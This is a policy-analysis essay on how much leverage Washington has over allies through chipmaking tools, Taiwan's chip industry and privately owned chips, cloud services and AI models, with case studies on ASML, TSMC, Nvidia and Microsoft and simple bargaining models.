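The Dutch parliament then wrote directly to Congress, an unusual step, as Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (2026) reported on 3 December. In the letter, parliament warned that the bill would replace partnership with coercion, according to Omroep Brabant's *Kamer schrijft opvallende brief aan collega's in Washington over ASML*. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" and planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

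The Netherlands also got support from the European Union. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said on 30 November that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", and that the EU had raised its concerns about the bill with the US trade representative. France's trade minister said that all the EU's instruments remained available, though Paris would not react impulsively, according to the Chinese state-run Global Times' *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies’ expense*. One such instrument, adopted in 2023, lets the EU answer economic coercion with tariffs and limits on trade or investment. South Korea and Taiwan had no such protection in the 1970s. The Netherlands has less to fear from Washington if the EU's 26 other members are willing to retaliate on its behalf and share the costs of a dispute.

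Šefčovič added that European controls were effective and that there was "no leakage". Even if he is right, that does not address the main objection of the bill's sponsors, which is to sales that European law allows.

The Dutch also complain of a double standard, because the United States still lets Nvidia sell some AI chips to China. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, said that this "doesn't make any sense". An ally could reasonably ask why it should stop selling chipmaking machines while an American company sells the chips they help make. But the complaint applies more to the Trump administration than to Congress. The chairmen of three House committees have called for three other technology export-control bills to pass along with the MATCH Act, so its supporters want to restrict American companies too.

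The sponsors have their own argument about fairness. Ricketts says that American toolmakers are losing Chinese sales to allied competitors. An investigation led by John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, found that five leading suppliers sold $26.2 billion of equipment to Chinese state-owned enterprises in 2024, up from $9.5 billion in 2022. Amuse on X cites these totals as evidence of a real problem, but they combine sales by American, Dutch and Japanese companies, so they don't show whether the allies took business that American companies had given up.

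The House text also forbids extensions that would harm American companies' technological lead over allied ones. That clause may be meant only to stop allied companies from profiting during a delay, but it gives the Dutch more reason to suspect that the bill is partly about commercial advantage.

### How much ASML could lose

Press reports give different figures for China's share of ASML's sales, probably because the company publishes one figure for machines and another for all its business. Zhang puts the share at 29.1 percent of total net sales in 2025. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) gives 33 percent, which seems to be the share of machine sales alone. The lower figure comes to about €9.5 billion of ASML's €32.7 billion revenue in 2025. ASML expects the share to fall to about 20 percent in 2026, and it was 19 percent in the first nine months. Tokyo Electron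 gets an even larger share of its revenue from China.

Estimates of the cost of a servicing ban differ even more. IO+ reported in October that people usually put ASML's lost service revenue at $1 billion to $1.5 billion. In November, it reported a warning from Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, that a full ban could cut revenue by 14 to 15 percent, or more than €4.5 billion at 2025 levels. The larger figure presumably includes lost sales of machines that Chinese companies would no longer buy if ASML couldn't maintain them.

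Washington may nevertheless gain most from the allies' cooperation on servicing. Two Chinese memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, have stockpiled enough DUV machines for about three years of expansion, so a ban on new sales would take time to hurt them. Without ASML's maintenance, yields at Chinese plants would fall within 12 to 18 months. Critics reply that Chinese engineers could take the machines apart and learn to maintain or copy them. A Chinese lithography company might also hire the local staff ASML no longer needed.

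Moolenaar and Dassen both expect China to try to replace ASML. Moolenaar says Beijing will use the machines it buys to build its own industry and "ultimately push ASML and others out of the market". Dassen thinks a ban would make China develop competing technology faster. Chinese suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. This growth fits Dassen's argument, but Beijing wanted its own industry before the controls began, so some of it would probably have happened anyway.

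If Dassen is right, using this leverage weakens it, as can happen with sanctions, because allied controls matter less once Chinese tools are good enough.

### Pressure from China

China can punish an ally for doing what Washington asks. In July 2023, days after the Dutch published their controls, Beijing announced that exports of gallium and germanium would need licences. Both metals are used in chips and other electronics, and China produces most of the world's supply. In 2024, while Washington was pressing Tokyo over servicing, press reports said Chinese officials had threatened Japan with severe economic retaliation. Toyota reportedly feared losing access to minerals it needed to make cars.

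Companies now face legal risk from both the American and Chinese governments. In 2026 China adopted decrees threatening heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. If the MATCH Act passed, ASML could violate American rules by repairing a machine in Shanghai and Chinese rules by refusing to. Beijing has condemned the bill as "technological terrorism", according to TV3's *ES ragina JAV neriboti ASML įrangos eksporto į Kiniją*.

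China also offers cooperation. When Dutch foreign minister Tom Berendsen visited Beijing in November 2026, he and his Chinese counterpart reaffirmed the importance of their consultations on export controls. During the visit, Berendsen told reporters that his government aimed to stop the MATCH Act. The Netherlands still sides with the United States, but it must also consider the reaction of China, another large partner.

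### Why complying costs more than it did in the 1970s

The Netherlands would lose billions in sales by matching American controls, and China would object. South Korea gave up less when it cancelled its French reprocessing plant, a small facility of doubtful commercial value, and it kept its American reactor loan. No rival power punished it, since the Soviet Union and China did not want South Korea to have nuclear weapons.

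If the Dutch refuse, the MATCH Act would have Washington block much the same exports that it wants them to block themselves. ASML would lose most of the sales either way, so the threat gives The Hague little commercial reason to comply. In South Korea's case, by contrast, Washington threatened to withhold something the country would otherwise have received.

An invented example shows when the threat could still work. Suppose the lost sales are worth 10 to the Netherlands. Chinese retaliation would cost it 6 if The Hague imposed the ban, but only 2 if Washington did, because Beijing would blame the Americans. Let A be the value the Dutch place on controlling their own exports, and let e be the chance that Washington enforces the law. Complying costs 16, so the Netherlands complies when

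16 < e × (12 + A)

If A is 3, the right-hand side is at most 15, so the Dutch refuse even when enforcement is certain. If A is 10, they comply when e is above about 0.73.

In September 2024 the Dutch government took over licensing for two machines that Washington was already controlling, which suggests that A is not trivial. But it could then judge each sale for itself. The MATCH Act would require a policy of denial, so taking over the licences would give the Dutch much less freedom. They also have reason to hope that e is below 1, because the administration could choose not to carry out the law, as Sjoerdsma has pointed out. Both texts would make that difficult, however.

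Miller argues that the sanctions laws of the 1970s strengthened American threats by letting governments know what to expect. The MATCH Act's supporters make a similar case for a fixed deadline. Amuse on X objects that the deadline would stop Trump from accepting a better bargain. Jetten might, for instance, offer to end servicing at the most advanced Chinese plants immediately if ASML could keep supplying some older ones. Under the act, Trump could accept this offer only if it had the same practical effect as the American controls. The Dutch would then have more reason to lobby Congress or wait than to make an offer.

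Washington could pay the Netherlands to comply or threaten to withdraw something else it values, such as lower tariffs or military protection. It does not appear to have linked American troops to ASML's exports. Such a threat would be hard to believe while Europe faces Russia, and many Europeans already doubt American protection. For now Washington is relying on its legal control over parts and technology, which can stop a Dutch machine from reaching China but doesn't give the Dutch government a reason to agree.

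## Taiwan's chip industry and American dependence on it

TSMC makes most of Nvidia's accelerators in Taiwan, so losing the island's chips would hurt American AI companies within weeks or months, whereas losing ASML's machines would slow the building of new American chip plants. When Washington made Taiwan close its nuclear laboratories in the 1970s, it put little of its own economy at risk. Today, a penalty harsh enough to stop Taiwan's factories would also hurt Nvidia, Apple and the companies that train AI models. This dependence on Taiwan limits what Washington can threaten, even though Taiwan still relies on American arms and hopes for American help in a war.

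### TSMC's share of the most advanced chips

American officials tend to quote very high figures for Taiwan's share of advanced chipmaking. In January 2026 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Taiwan made 97 percent of high-end chips. In the New York Times investigation *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*, Mickle considers this slightly too high and gives 90 percent. Staff at the US International Trade Commission put Taiwan's share of capacity for the most advanced chips at 92 percent, apparently using data from 2023 or earlier.

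Bloomberg Economics (2026) gives a lower estimate with a clearer basis. It uses production capacity in 2024 and finds that Taiwan makes 62 percent of the most advanced logic chips, which process data instead of storing it. TSMC owns nearly all of that capacity. The estimates may also differ because they define "most advanced" differently.

TSMC earns 70 percent of the world's foundry revenue, which comes from manufacturing chips that other companies design, and it is even more dominant in AI. It makes Nvidia's accelerators and OpenAI's first in-house AI chip, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*. The American economy as a whole is less exposed, since Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwan supplies only about 44 percent of the country's logic chip imports.

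### What a stoppage would cost the United States

Bloomberg Economics has modelled a Chinese blockade of Taiwan and a war between the United States and China. The consulting firm McKinsey wrote an earlier, confidential study for the American chip industry's trade association, and Mickle reports its main results.

| Study | Scenario | American loss |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Economics, 2026 | China blockades Taiwan for a year | 3.2% of GDP in the first year |
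| Bloomberg Economics, 2026 | The United States and China fight for a year | 6.6% of GDP in the first year |
| McKinsey, 2022 | Taiwan's chip supply stops | 11% of economic output, or $2.5 trillion |

Bloomberg Economics assumes that industries using chips cut their output in proportion to the chips they lose. In its blockade scenario, production falls by 60 percent for smartphones and other advanced electronics and by 30 percent for cars and home electronics. The model also includes 50 percent tariffs between the United States and China, smaller tariffs between China and America's allies, and a shock to financial markets. These account for some of the 3.2 percent, but the chip shortage accounts for most of it.

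The true loss could still be higher, because American share prices and investment depend heavily on optimism about AI, and a halt in Taiwan could set off a worse crash than the one modelled. Stockpiles would reduce the loss, but Bloomberg expects them to run out within weeks, while McKinsey thought many of the biggest American technology companies could keep operating for several months. McKinsey's report is confidential, so outsiders can't check why its estimate is more than three times Bloomberg's figure for a blockade.

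A November 2023 working paper by Lin Jones and colleagues at the trade commission estimates that a major disruption would make logic chips 59 percent more expensive in the United States (cited in ITIF 2025).

Bloomberg's scenarios begin with Chinese action, but the blockade figure is a reasonable guide to how much the American economy would lose if an American penalty shut down Taiwan's chip plants for a year. A loss of 3.2 percent in an economy of about $30 trillion is roughly $1 trillion.

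### Which threats are believable

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Washington and Taipei each want a concession worth 20 to them. A threat is then believable only if the side making it would lose less than 20 by carrying it out.

| Threat | Loss to Taiwan | Loss to the United States | Believable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington cuts off TSMC's American tools and software | 60 | 50 | No |
| Washington stops protecting Taiwan | 80 | 40 | Only if the president sees a much smaller loss |
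| Washington raises tariffs on goods other than chips | 8 | 2 | Yes |
| Washington delays an arms sale | 6 | 1 | Yes |
| Taipei stops selling chips to American companies | 70 | 50 | No |
| Taipei keeps its newest technology at home | 1 | 5 | Yes |

Taiwan would give up something it valued at less than 8 to avoid the tariffs, but not something it valued at 30. Any threat severe enough to change its mind would hurt Washington more than the concession would help it. Washington can therefore still win small concessions from Taiwan, but reverse dependence makes large ones much harder to get.

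In April 2025 President Trump announced a 32 percent tariff on Taiwanese goods but exempted semiconductors. A tariff on chips is harder to use as a threat because American buyers would pay part of it. ITIF's *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (2026) models rates of 10, 25 and 50 percent and treats each as a price increase for American users of computers, smartphones and AI tools.

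A threat to stop protecting Taiwan is more believable the less the president thinks the island matters. If a president put the American loss at 15 instead of 40, the threat in the table would become believable. The United States has no defence treaty with Taiwan and avoids saying whether it would fight for it. During the 2024 campaign, Trump suggested that Taiwan should "pay insurance" for its defence. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has said that chip production should be split "50-50" between the two countries, which made many Taiwanese worry about the American commitment to defend them, according to Chung in *Has Lutnick signalled the end of Taiwan's 'silicon shield' against Beijing?*.

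Delaying arms sales would be easier. *Taiwan's global AI role pivotal, US analyst says* (Fan, 2026) reports that David Feith, a former White House official, spoke in June 2026 of possible delays after Trump's meeting with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. But a delay meant to please Beijing gives Taipei little reason to make concessions, because the weapons might not arrive even if it conceded.

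Taipei has even less reason to stop selling chips to American companies. The industry made up 13 to 15 percent of Taiwan's economy in recent years, according to the USITC. The United States is also Taiwan's most important backer and arms supplier, and Taipei is unlikely to cut off a country it hopes will help it against an invasion. In September 2026 the deputy foreign minister, Francois Wu, said that Taiwan used technology "to connect with the world, not to control it", according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles as it faces pressure* (2026). Taiwan can more easily refuse to move its best technology abroad, since that only requires it to keep the technology at home, as it does now.

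### From subsidies to the January 2026 trade deal

Washington could make its larger threats more believable by needing Taiwan less. President Biden tried to do this with the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which offered $50 billion in subsidies for semiconductor investment in the United States. TSMC committed more than $50 billion to a second and third plant in Arizona. But American customers were reluctant to order chips that cost over 25 percent more and were a generation behind those from Taiwan. In July 2023 the heads of American intelligence told the chief executives of Apple, Nvidia and AMD that China might move against Taiwan in 2027. Mickle reports that the companies still placed no significant new orders.

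The Trump administration relied on tariff threats instead. Early in 2025 Lutnick told TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, that the company could either run the struggling factories of its American rival Intel or build more of its own in the United States. TSMC added $100 billion to its planned American investment. That September Lutnick told chip executives that companies should buy half their semiconductors from American plants or pay a 100 percent tariff.

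On 15 January 2026 the United States and Taiwan signed a trade deal through the offices they use in place of embassies. According to *US, Taiwan reach trade deal with lower tariffs* (Kapoor, 2026), the general US tariff on Taiwanese goods fell from 20 percent to 15 percent. In return, Taiwanese companies are to invest at least $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan is to guarantee at least $250 billion in credit for further investment. Taiwan would have to pay on these guarantees only if borrowers couldn't repay their loans, so the guarantees may cost it far less than their face value.

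The deal also links future chip tariffs to construction. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* explains that a company building a plant in the United States may import up to 2.5 times its planned capacity without paying these tariffs. Once the plant is complete, the limit falls to 1.5 times. A company building a plant for 100,000 wafers a year could import 250,000 duty-free during construction but only 150,000 afterwards, unless it started another plant.

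The threats continued after the deal. The next day Lutnick warned that chipmaking countries such as Taiwan and South Korea could face a 100 percent tariff on semiconductors if they did not invest in the United States, according to Financial News' *Lutnick warns of 100% tariffs on semiconductors if no U.S. investment* (2026). In September he said new chip tariffs were coming for companies that did not manufacture in America. An executive at ASE, a Taiwanese company that packages chips, said of building abroad, "I don't think we have a choice not to do that."

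Lutnick says the aim is to bring 40 percent of Taiwan's semiconductor supply chain to the United States. In September he went further and claimed that Taiwan had agreed to move 40 percent of its chip production. Taiwanese trade officials did not respond when Chen and Chi asked about this claim for *Lutnick*, and neither the Commerce Department's published summary of the deal nor the Taiwanese government's sets such a target.

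The figure could also mean either that Taiwan moves 40 of every 100 units of capacity to the United States and keeps 60, or that Taiwan keeps all 100 and the United States adds about 67 new units to reach 40 percent of the total. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the 40 percent refers to new capacity (Chen and Chen, 2026, *Jensen Huang clarifies 40% Taiwan chip capacity is new*). That would be much easier for Taiwan to accept, but it would require far more construction.

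Washington also got help with export controls. Under a fuller trade agreement that followed the January deal, Taiwan plans to align its rules with the US foreign direct product rule (Chuang, 2026, *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment*). Shipping restricted AI chips or servers to China without permission would become a crime, though the economy minister has given no date. Taiwan should lose little from this, because TSMC can sell the chips to other buyers. TSMC's sales rose by 51 percent in the third quarter of 2026 (Asianet Newsable, *Amid TSMC-Terafab Talks, Taiwan Said To Be Mulling Greater Curbs*).

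Taiwan's help would matter if Washington ever wanted to limit how many accelerators other allies could buy. Taiwan has its own reasons to keep chips from China, which claims the island, but it might be less willing to refuse customers in Japan or France.

### Arizona and Taiwan's newest processes

In July 2026 TSMC raised its planned American investment by another $100 billion to $265 billion. The plan now covers 12 manufacturing and packaging facilities, according to NIST, a US government agency. The Korea Times' *Trump heads to Arizona next week for high-stakes expansion* (2026) reports that Trump was due to speak on 4 December at the groundbreaking for the fifth phase of TSMC's Arizona site.

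By late September Taiwan's economics ministry had approved only $44 billion of this investment, or about 17 percent (Focus Taiwan's *Economics Ministry approves US$44B in TSMC U.S. investments since 2020* (2026)). TSMC applies in stages and has yet to submit most of the investment for approval, so the low share is not evidence that Taipei is blocking the plan.

Taiwan's N-2 rule also limits TSMC abroad to processes at least two generations behind its most advanced ones at home, according to Taiwan News. The government has not been consistent about this. An earlier economy minister, J.W. Kuo, said TSMC could decide for itself whether to make its most advanced chips in the United States (Bamboo Works' *Taiwan lifts advanced chip manufacturing export restrictions for U.S*). But after TSMC's announcement in July, the cabinet said it would work to keep the most advanced technology in Taiwan.

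TSMC can still make AI chips in Arizona under the rule, because designers don't always use the newest process. It produced wafers there for Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators in October 2025, shortly before its newest process entered commercial production in Taiwan. But those wafers had to go to Taiwan for packaging, which connects the separate chips in an accelerator. Until enough packaging plants open in the United States, a halt to packaging in Taiwan could stop American companies from using chips made in Arizona.

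Trump expects the United States to have half of chip manufacturing by the end of his term in 2029. SEMI, the industry's global association, projects a share of only 10 percent in 2030, about the same as in 2020, because Taiwan, China and others are building too. TSMC has 19 advanced chip and packaging plants in Taiwan and is working on 13 more (The Tribune's *Taiwan clears USD 44 billion in TSMC investments for United States expansion*). American plants also need workers, but Philip Wong, a Stanford professor and former TSMC chief scientist, found that only 17 percent of his former doctoral students worked for companies that make chips (The Business Times' *Why Trump's tech dreams are quietly crumbling*).

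### The silicon shield

Many Taiwanese hope that the world's need for their chips will protect the island, an idea called the silicon shield. The shield is partly meant to deter China from attacking, since China would also suffer if the factories stopped. The other half of the idea, which bears on American leverage, is the claim that the United States needs the chips too much to let Taiwan fall.

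Those who believe this can cite the damage estimates and the slow progress in Arizona. Feith dismisses rumours that the United States will stop needing Taiwan within 18 months. In November 2026, United Daily News quoted Eyck Freymann of the Hoover Institution as saying that Arizona's plants would stop running without Taiwanese help. He thinks Taiwan will help the United States diversify, but never so much that Washington no longer needs the island.

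Even some opponents of defending Taiwan worry that its chip industry helps secure American protection. In *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, Goldstein (2026) warns that TSMC's American investment may come to look like a bribe for military protection, and argues that protecting chip plants would not justify a war with China.

Others fear that every new American plant weakens the shield, because the less the United States would lose by abandoning Taiwan, the more believable a threat to do so becomes. But Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War* (and is not the Miller who studies sanctions), rejects the claim that Washington is hollowing out Taiwan's industry and says the industry is doing better than ever. Both views could be right, since plants that make little difference now may matter a great deal in ten years.

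A third view is that chips never determined American policy. Washington supported Taiwan for decades because of geopolitics, democracy and the wish to contain China. It sent an aircraft carrier through the Taiwan Strait during the 1996 crisis, long before the AI boom. Trump questioned the case for defending Taiwan even though American companies already relied heavily on its chips. This is good evidence that dependence does not guarantee protection, but it doesn't show that dependence has no effect, because Trump might have been even less committed to a Taiwan without TSMC.

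The shield may also work better before a war than during one, because dependence on Taiwan's chips gives Washington a strong reason to sell the island weapons and deter an attack, but a weaker reason to fight once the chips have stopped coming. American troops could not easily keep the factories running, since fighting or power cuts might shut them down and engineers might refuse to work. Bloomberg estimates that a war would cost the United States about twice as much in its first year as a blockade would. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* warns that supporting Taiwanese resistance could cause economic turbulence too long and severe to be politically sustainable in the United States.

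## Private firms hold the chips, the cloud and the models

In 1975 the US government itself controlled most of what it threatened to withhold from South Korea. It owned the American uranium enrichment plants and lent the money through the Export-Import Bank. Private companies such as Westinghouse built the reactors, but the government had to approve every export of a reactor or its fuel.

The chips, cloud services and AI models belong to companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. The US government can refuse an export licence, impose sanctions, or put a foreign buyer on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. Otherwise it has to persuade the company, which can lobby the government in turn. An ally deciding how seriously to take an American threat therefore has to guess how both the president and the suppliers will act.

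### Nvidia's sales to China

China is an adversary, but Nvidia's efforts to sell there are the best evidence of how a supplier can change American export controls. Washington has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied for months to loosen the rules, arguing that keeping American chipmakers out of China could help their Chinese competitors. In December 2025 President Trump, who had met Xi Jinping, said Nvidia could sell its H200, an older AI chip, to approved Chinese customers.

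On 15 January 2026, BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, published a new policy on licences to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. The bureau would now judge each application separately instead of presuming refusal. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the number sold to American customers for use in the United States, or reduce the supply available to those customers. Chinese buyers had to screen for prohibited users, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.

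The United States also charged a 25 percent tariff on H200s that passed through the country on their way to China, so it earned money from sales it had until recently tried to prevent. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and sending them to America for testing made them imports that Washington could tax.

Few chips moved at first. By February Nvidia had a licence to export small amounts but had earned no revenue from it, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports*. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people as saying that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, pressed his staff to approve sales faster. In July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain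 'trivial' despite approvals*). Sales then rose, and Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November it said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

By then Beijing was limiting the trade more than Washington was, so the chips gave Washington little leverage. The United States had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, because China wanted its companies to buy domestic chips. The American licenses reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of that allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

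Trump also wanted better relations with Xi, so Huang's lobbying was probably not the only reason for the new policy. But Kessler defended the policy by saying that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem", which is close to Nvidia's argument. If a company can win permission to sell to the main target of American export controls, it should find it easier to argue for sales to a customer in France or Japan. Industry had already helped defeat the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited sales to several allies.

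Nvidia's success also had limits. The company had to accept American testing, a cap and a tariff, and it never got permission to sell its more advanced Blackwell chips to China. After the scandal over one of its customers, House Speaker Mike Johnson said there was a growing consensus in Congress on limiting chip exports.

### Megaspeed and the problem of resale

That customer was Megaspeed, a Singapore company that Alice Huang founded in 2023 to rent out computing power. According to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), Nvidia approved the company within four days of its creation, and Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

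AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), a Reuters report, describes internal records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. They include $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware subject to American export controls on China. Some of the largest contracts involved Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of China's Alibaba. One entry lists a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems.

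These records don't show that any hardware reached China, or who used the computing power. Much of this business may have been legal, because it took place before the November 2026 rule on remote access. More seriously, Bloomberg reports that two Chinese companies installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says Huang left in August 2025. Alibaba says Apex never diverted chips in violation of American restrictions.

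The government acted slowly. American investigators opened a case in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia had already made the sales when it put Megaspeed, a foreign customer, on an internal "no sell" list the next month, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies to the Entity List until 23 November 2026, 17 months later.

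Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, argued that blacklisting Megaspeed would have almost no effect on its access to Nvidia chips. The Commerce Department had left out a designation that extends the blacklist to goods made abroad with American technology, and TSMC makes most of the chips in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* argues, however, that a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced accelerators, so the omission should matter only for weaker chips.

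The case also led to a crisis at the top of Nvidia. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November after reports that he had had an affair with Alice Huang, whom American officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies this, and the attorney general said that day that the Justice Department had reached no conclusion, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom* (2026). Nvidia's board at first ruled out his return but reinstated him on 23 November, the day of the Megaspeed listing, after Trump had publicly called for it. Trump said, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do" (Huamani and Madhani, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, 2026).

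On 1 December Jensen Huang testified privately to two House committees. Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, said afterwards that Huang had acknowledged that some American AI chips had been diverted to China, which he had previously denied, but had not specifically said that the chips were Nvidia's (WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026)). The Republican summary, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), reports that Huang could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or what checks it had made. Nvidia says its policy is to comply with export controls. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Justice Department are still investigating the company, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO amid pressure from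 Trump, investors*.

Trump apparently helped to restore Huang as Nvidia's chief executive, although the government had no legal power to appoint him. This is a sign of how much informal influence the government has over the company. But Huang had campaigned for looser export controls, and Nvidia may also have influence over the government. Huang testified that the White House had solicited a donation from Nvidia for Trump's new ballroom, reportedly $25 million, and that he considered it an "honor" to contribute.

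An ally under an American embargo might also try to buy chips through intermediaries. In the earlier example, an ally that valued an unrestricted AI programme at 10 gave in to the threat of a four-year chip embargo, because a 0.6 chance of losing 25 meant an expected loss of 15. If it could get enough chips from resellers to cut the loss from 25 to 15, the expected loss would fall to 9, less than the value of the programme, and it would ignore the threat. South Korea had no comparable way to replace a government loan, or to get a reprocessing plant once France had agreed to cancel the contract.

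### Two cut-offs by Microsoft

In 2025 Microsoft was involved in two disputes over access to its cloud services, one after an American sanctions order and the other after Microsoft acted on its own initiative.

Trump authorised sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in February 2025, after the court issued an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. The first target was the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, a British lawyer working in The Hague. The order forbade Americans and American companies to provide him with services. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

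Microsoft disputes part of this account. Its president, Brad Smith, said in June that the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. But Microsoft had acknowledged being in contact with the ICC throughout a process that ended in the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. Both statements can be true if he lost access while the rest of the court kept it. Neither makes clear whether Microsoft or the court decided to disconnect him.

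In either case, an American order aimed at one person had disrupted the work of a court based in the Netherlands, an American ally. The order also gave the court a reason to stop using Microsoft's office software, and that October the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace it with openDesk, an open-source package developed for the German government.

At the end of April, shortly before the email story appeared, Microsoft tried to reassure its European customers by promising to challenge in court any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. It also said it would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland, which European partners could use if it had to stop. These commitments would make an American cut-off slower and less certain, and would soften its effects. But Microsoft did not promise to disobey an order if it lost in court.

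The second dispute concerned Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner publications reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a vast scale, partly in a data centre in the Netherlands. Microsoft reviewed the claims and found evidence supporting parts of the report. On 25 September it announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, because its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. It kept its other contracts with Israel, including those for cybersecurity.

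Nixon had refused to hold back fighter jets to stop Israel's nuclear programme, whereas Microsoft withdrew a service from an Israeli military unit without an order from Washington. The stakes were far lower in Microsoft's case, and the unit had alternatives, with the Guardian reporting that it planned to move the data to Amazon. A company acting alone cannot stop its competitors from taking over the customer, but an American government order could have bound Amazon too.

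### Access to the most capable models

AI developers also decide who may use models they consider too dangerous to sell freely. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It offered the model to selected organisations so they could repair their systems first. Most of the partners it named were large American companies, such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase.

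OpenAI instead sold a version of its GPT-6 Astra model that refuses advanced hacking requests, and limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios (September 2026), *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. An ally's companies could therefore use Astra for most work, but not for the most advanced cyber defence.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Astra before release with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, according to *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026). The institute had also tested Mythos Preview. These tests let Britain learn what the models could do and warn its banks and power companies. But permission to test a model is much narrower than permission to use it across a country's networks, and OpenAI and Anthropic could decide whether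 to grant either.

The companies set these limits under their own safety policies, so the limits are poor evidence that Washington can use the models against an ally. They do mean that Washington might offer an ally access to the full version of a model. An ally that has never had the full version cannot be threatened with losing it, but it might accept a condition to get it. This would be an inducement of the kind Coe discusses, and it would work only if the ally could not get access directly from the company. Washington would have to persuade the developers to let it decide who gets access, or find a legal power to make them.

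### Does private ownership weaken the threat?

Private ownership may weaken Washington's threat to cut off a customer, because the companies lose revenue from a cutoff and lobby against it. Resellers can undo part of a cutoff's effect. A state-owned enrichment plant also lost revenue when it refused a customer, but it had no shareholders and did not campaign against its own government's policy.

Those who think the threat is stronger can point to the worldwide reach of American export controls and sanctions. Severe penalties give companies a reason to refuse even business the law might allow. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before the blacklisting. The government therefore doesn't need to find and stop each transaction itself, and companies can close an account faster than officials can write a rule.

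Overcompliance can weaken leverage if the ally remains cut off after giving in. After the 2015 nuclear agreement lifted many sanctions on Iran, large European banks still stayed away because they feared the remaining American penalties. In the earlier model, overcompliance raises q, the chance that a state suffers the loss even if it complies. The table uses invented probabilities for an ally that values its AI programme at 10 and would lose 40 in a cut-off.

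| Who controls the supply | p if the ally defies | q if it complies | (p − q) × L | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government alone | 0.5 | 0.1 | 16 | Complies |
| Companies that lobby against a cut-off | 0.3 | 0.1 | 8 | Defies |
| Cautious companies that return after the dispute | 0.8 | 0.1 | 28 | Complies |
| Cautious companies that stay away | 0.8 | 0.6 | 8 | Defies |

Cautious companies help Washington only if they resume supply promptly. If they stay away, the ally is more likely to lose its supply than it would be under a government monopoly, but it has less reason to give in.

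Which row applies probably depends on the customer's size. A bank or cloud company earns little from one sanctioned official or a small foreign firm, so it has good reason to drop the customer and little reason to return. An allied government and its industries are worth billions in sales. Microsoft promised to sue on behalf of its European government customers, and Nvidia spent years lobbying for access to China. Private ownership therefore probably makes Washington less willing to order companies to cut off a whole country, though they would most likely obey such an order.

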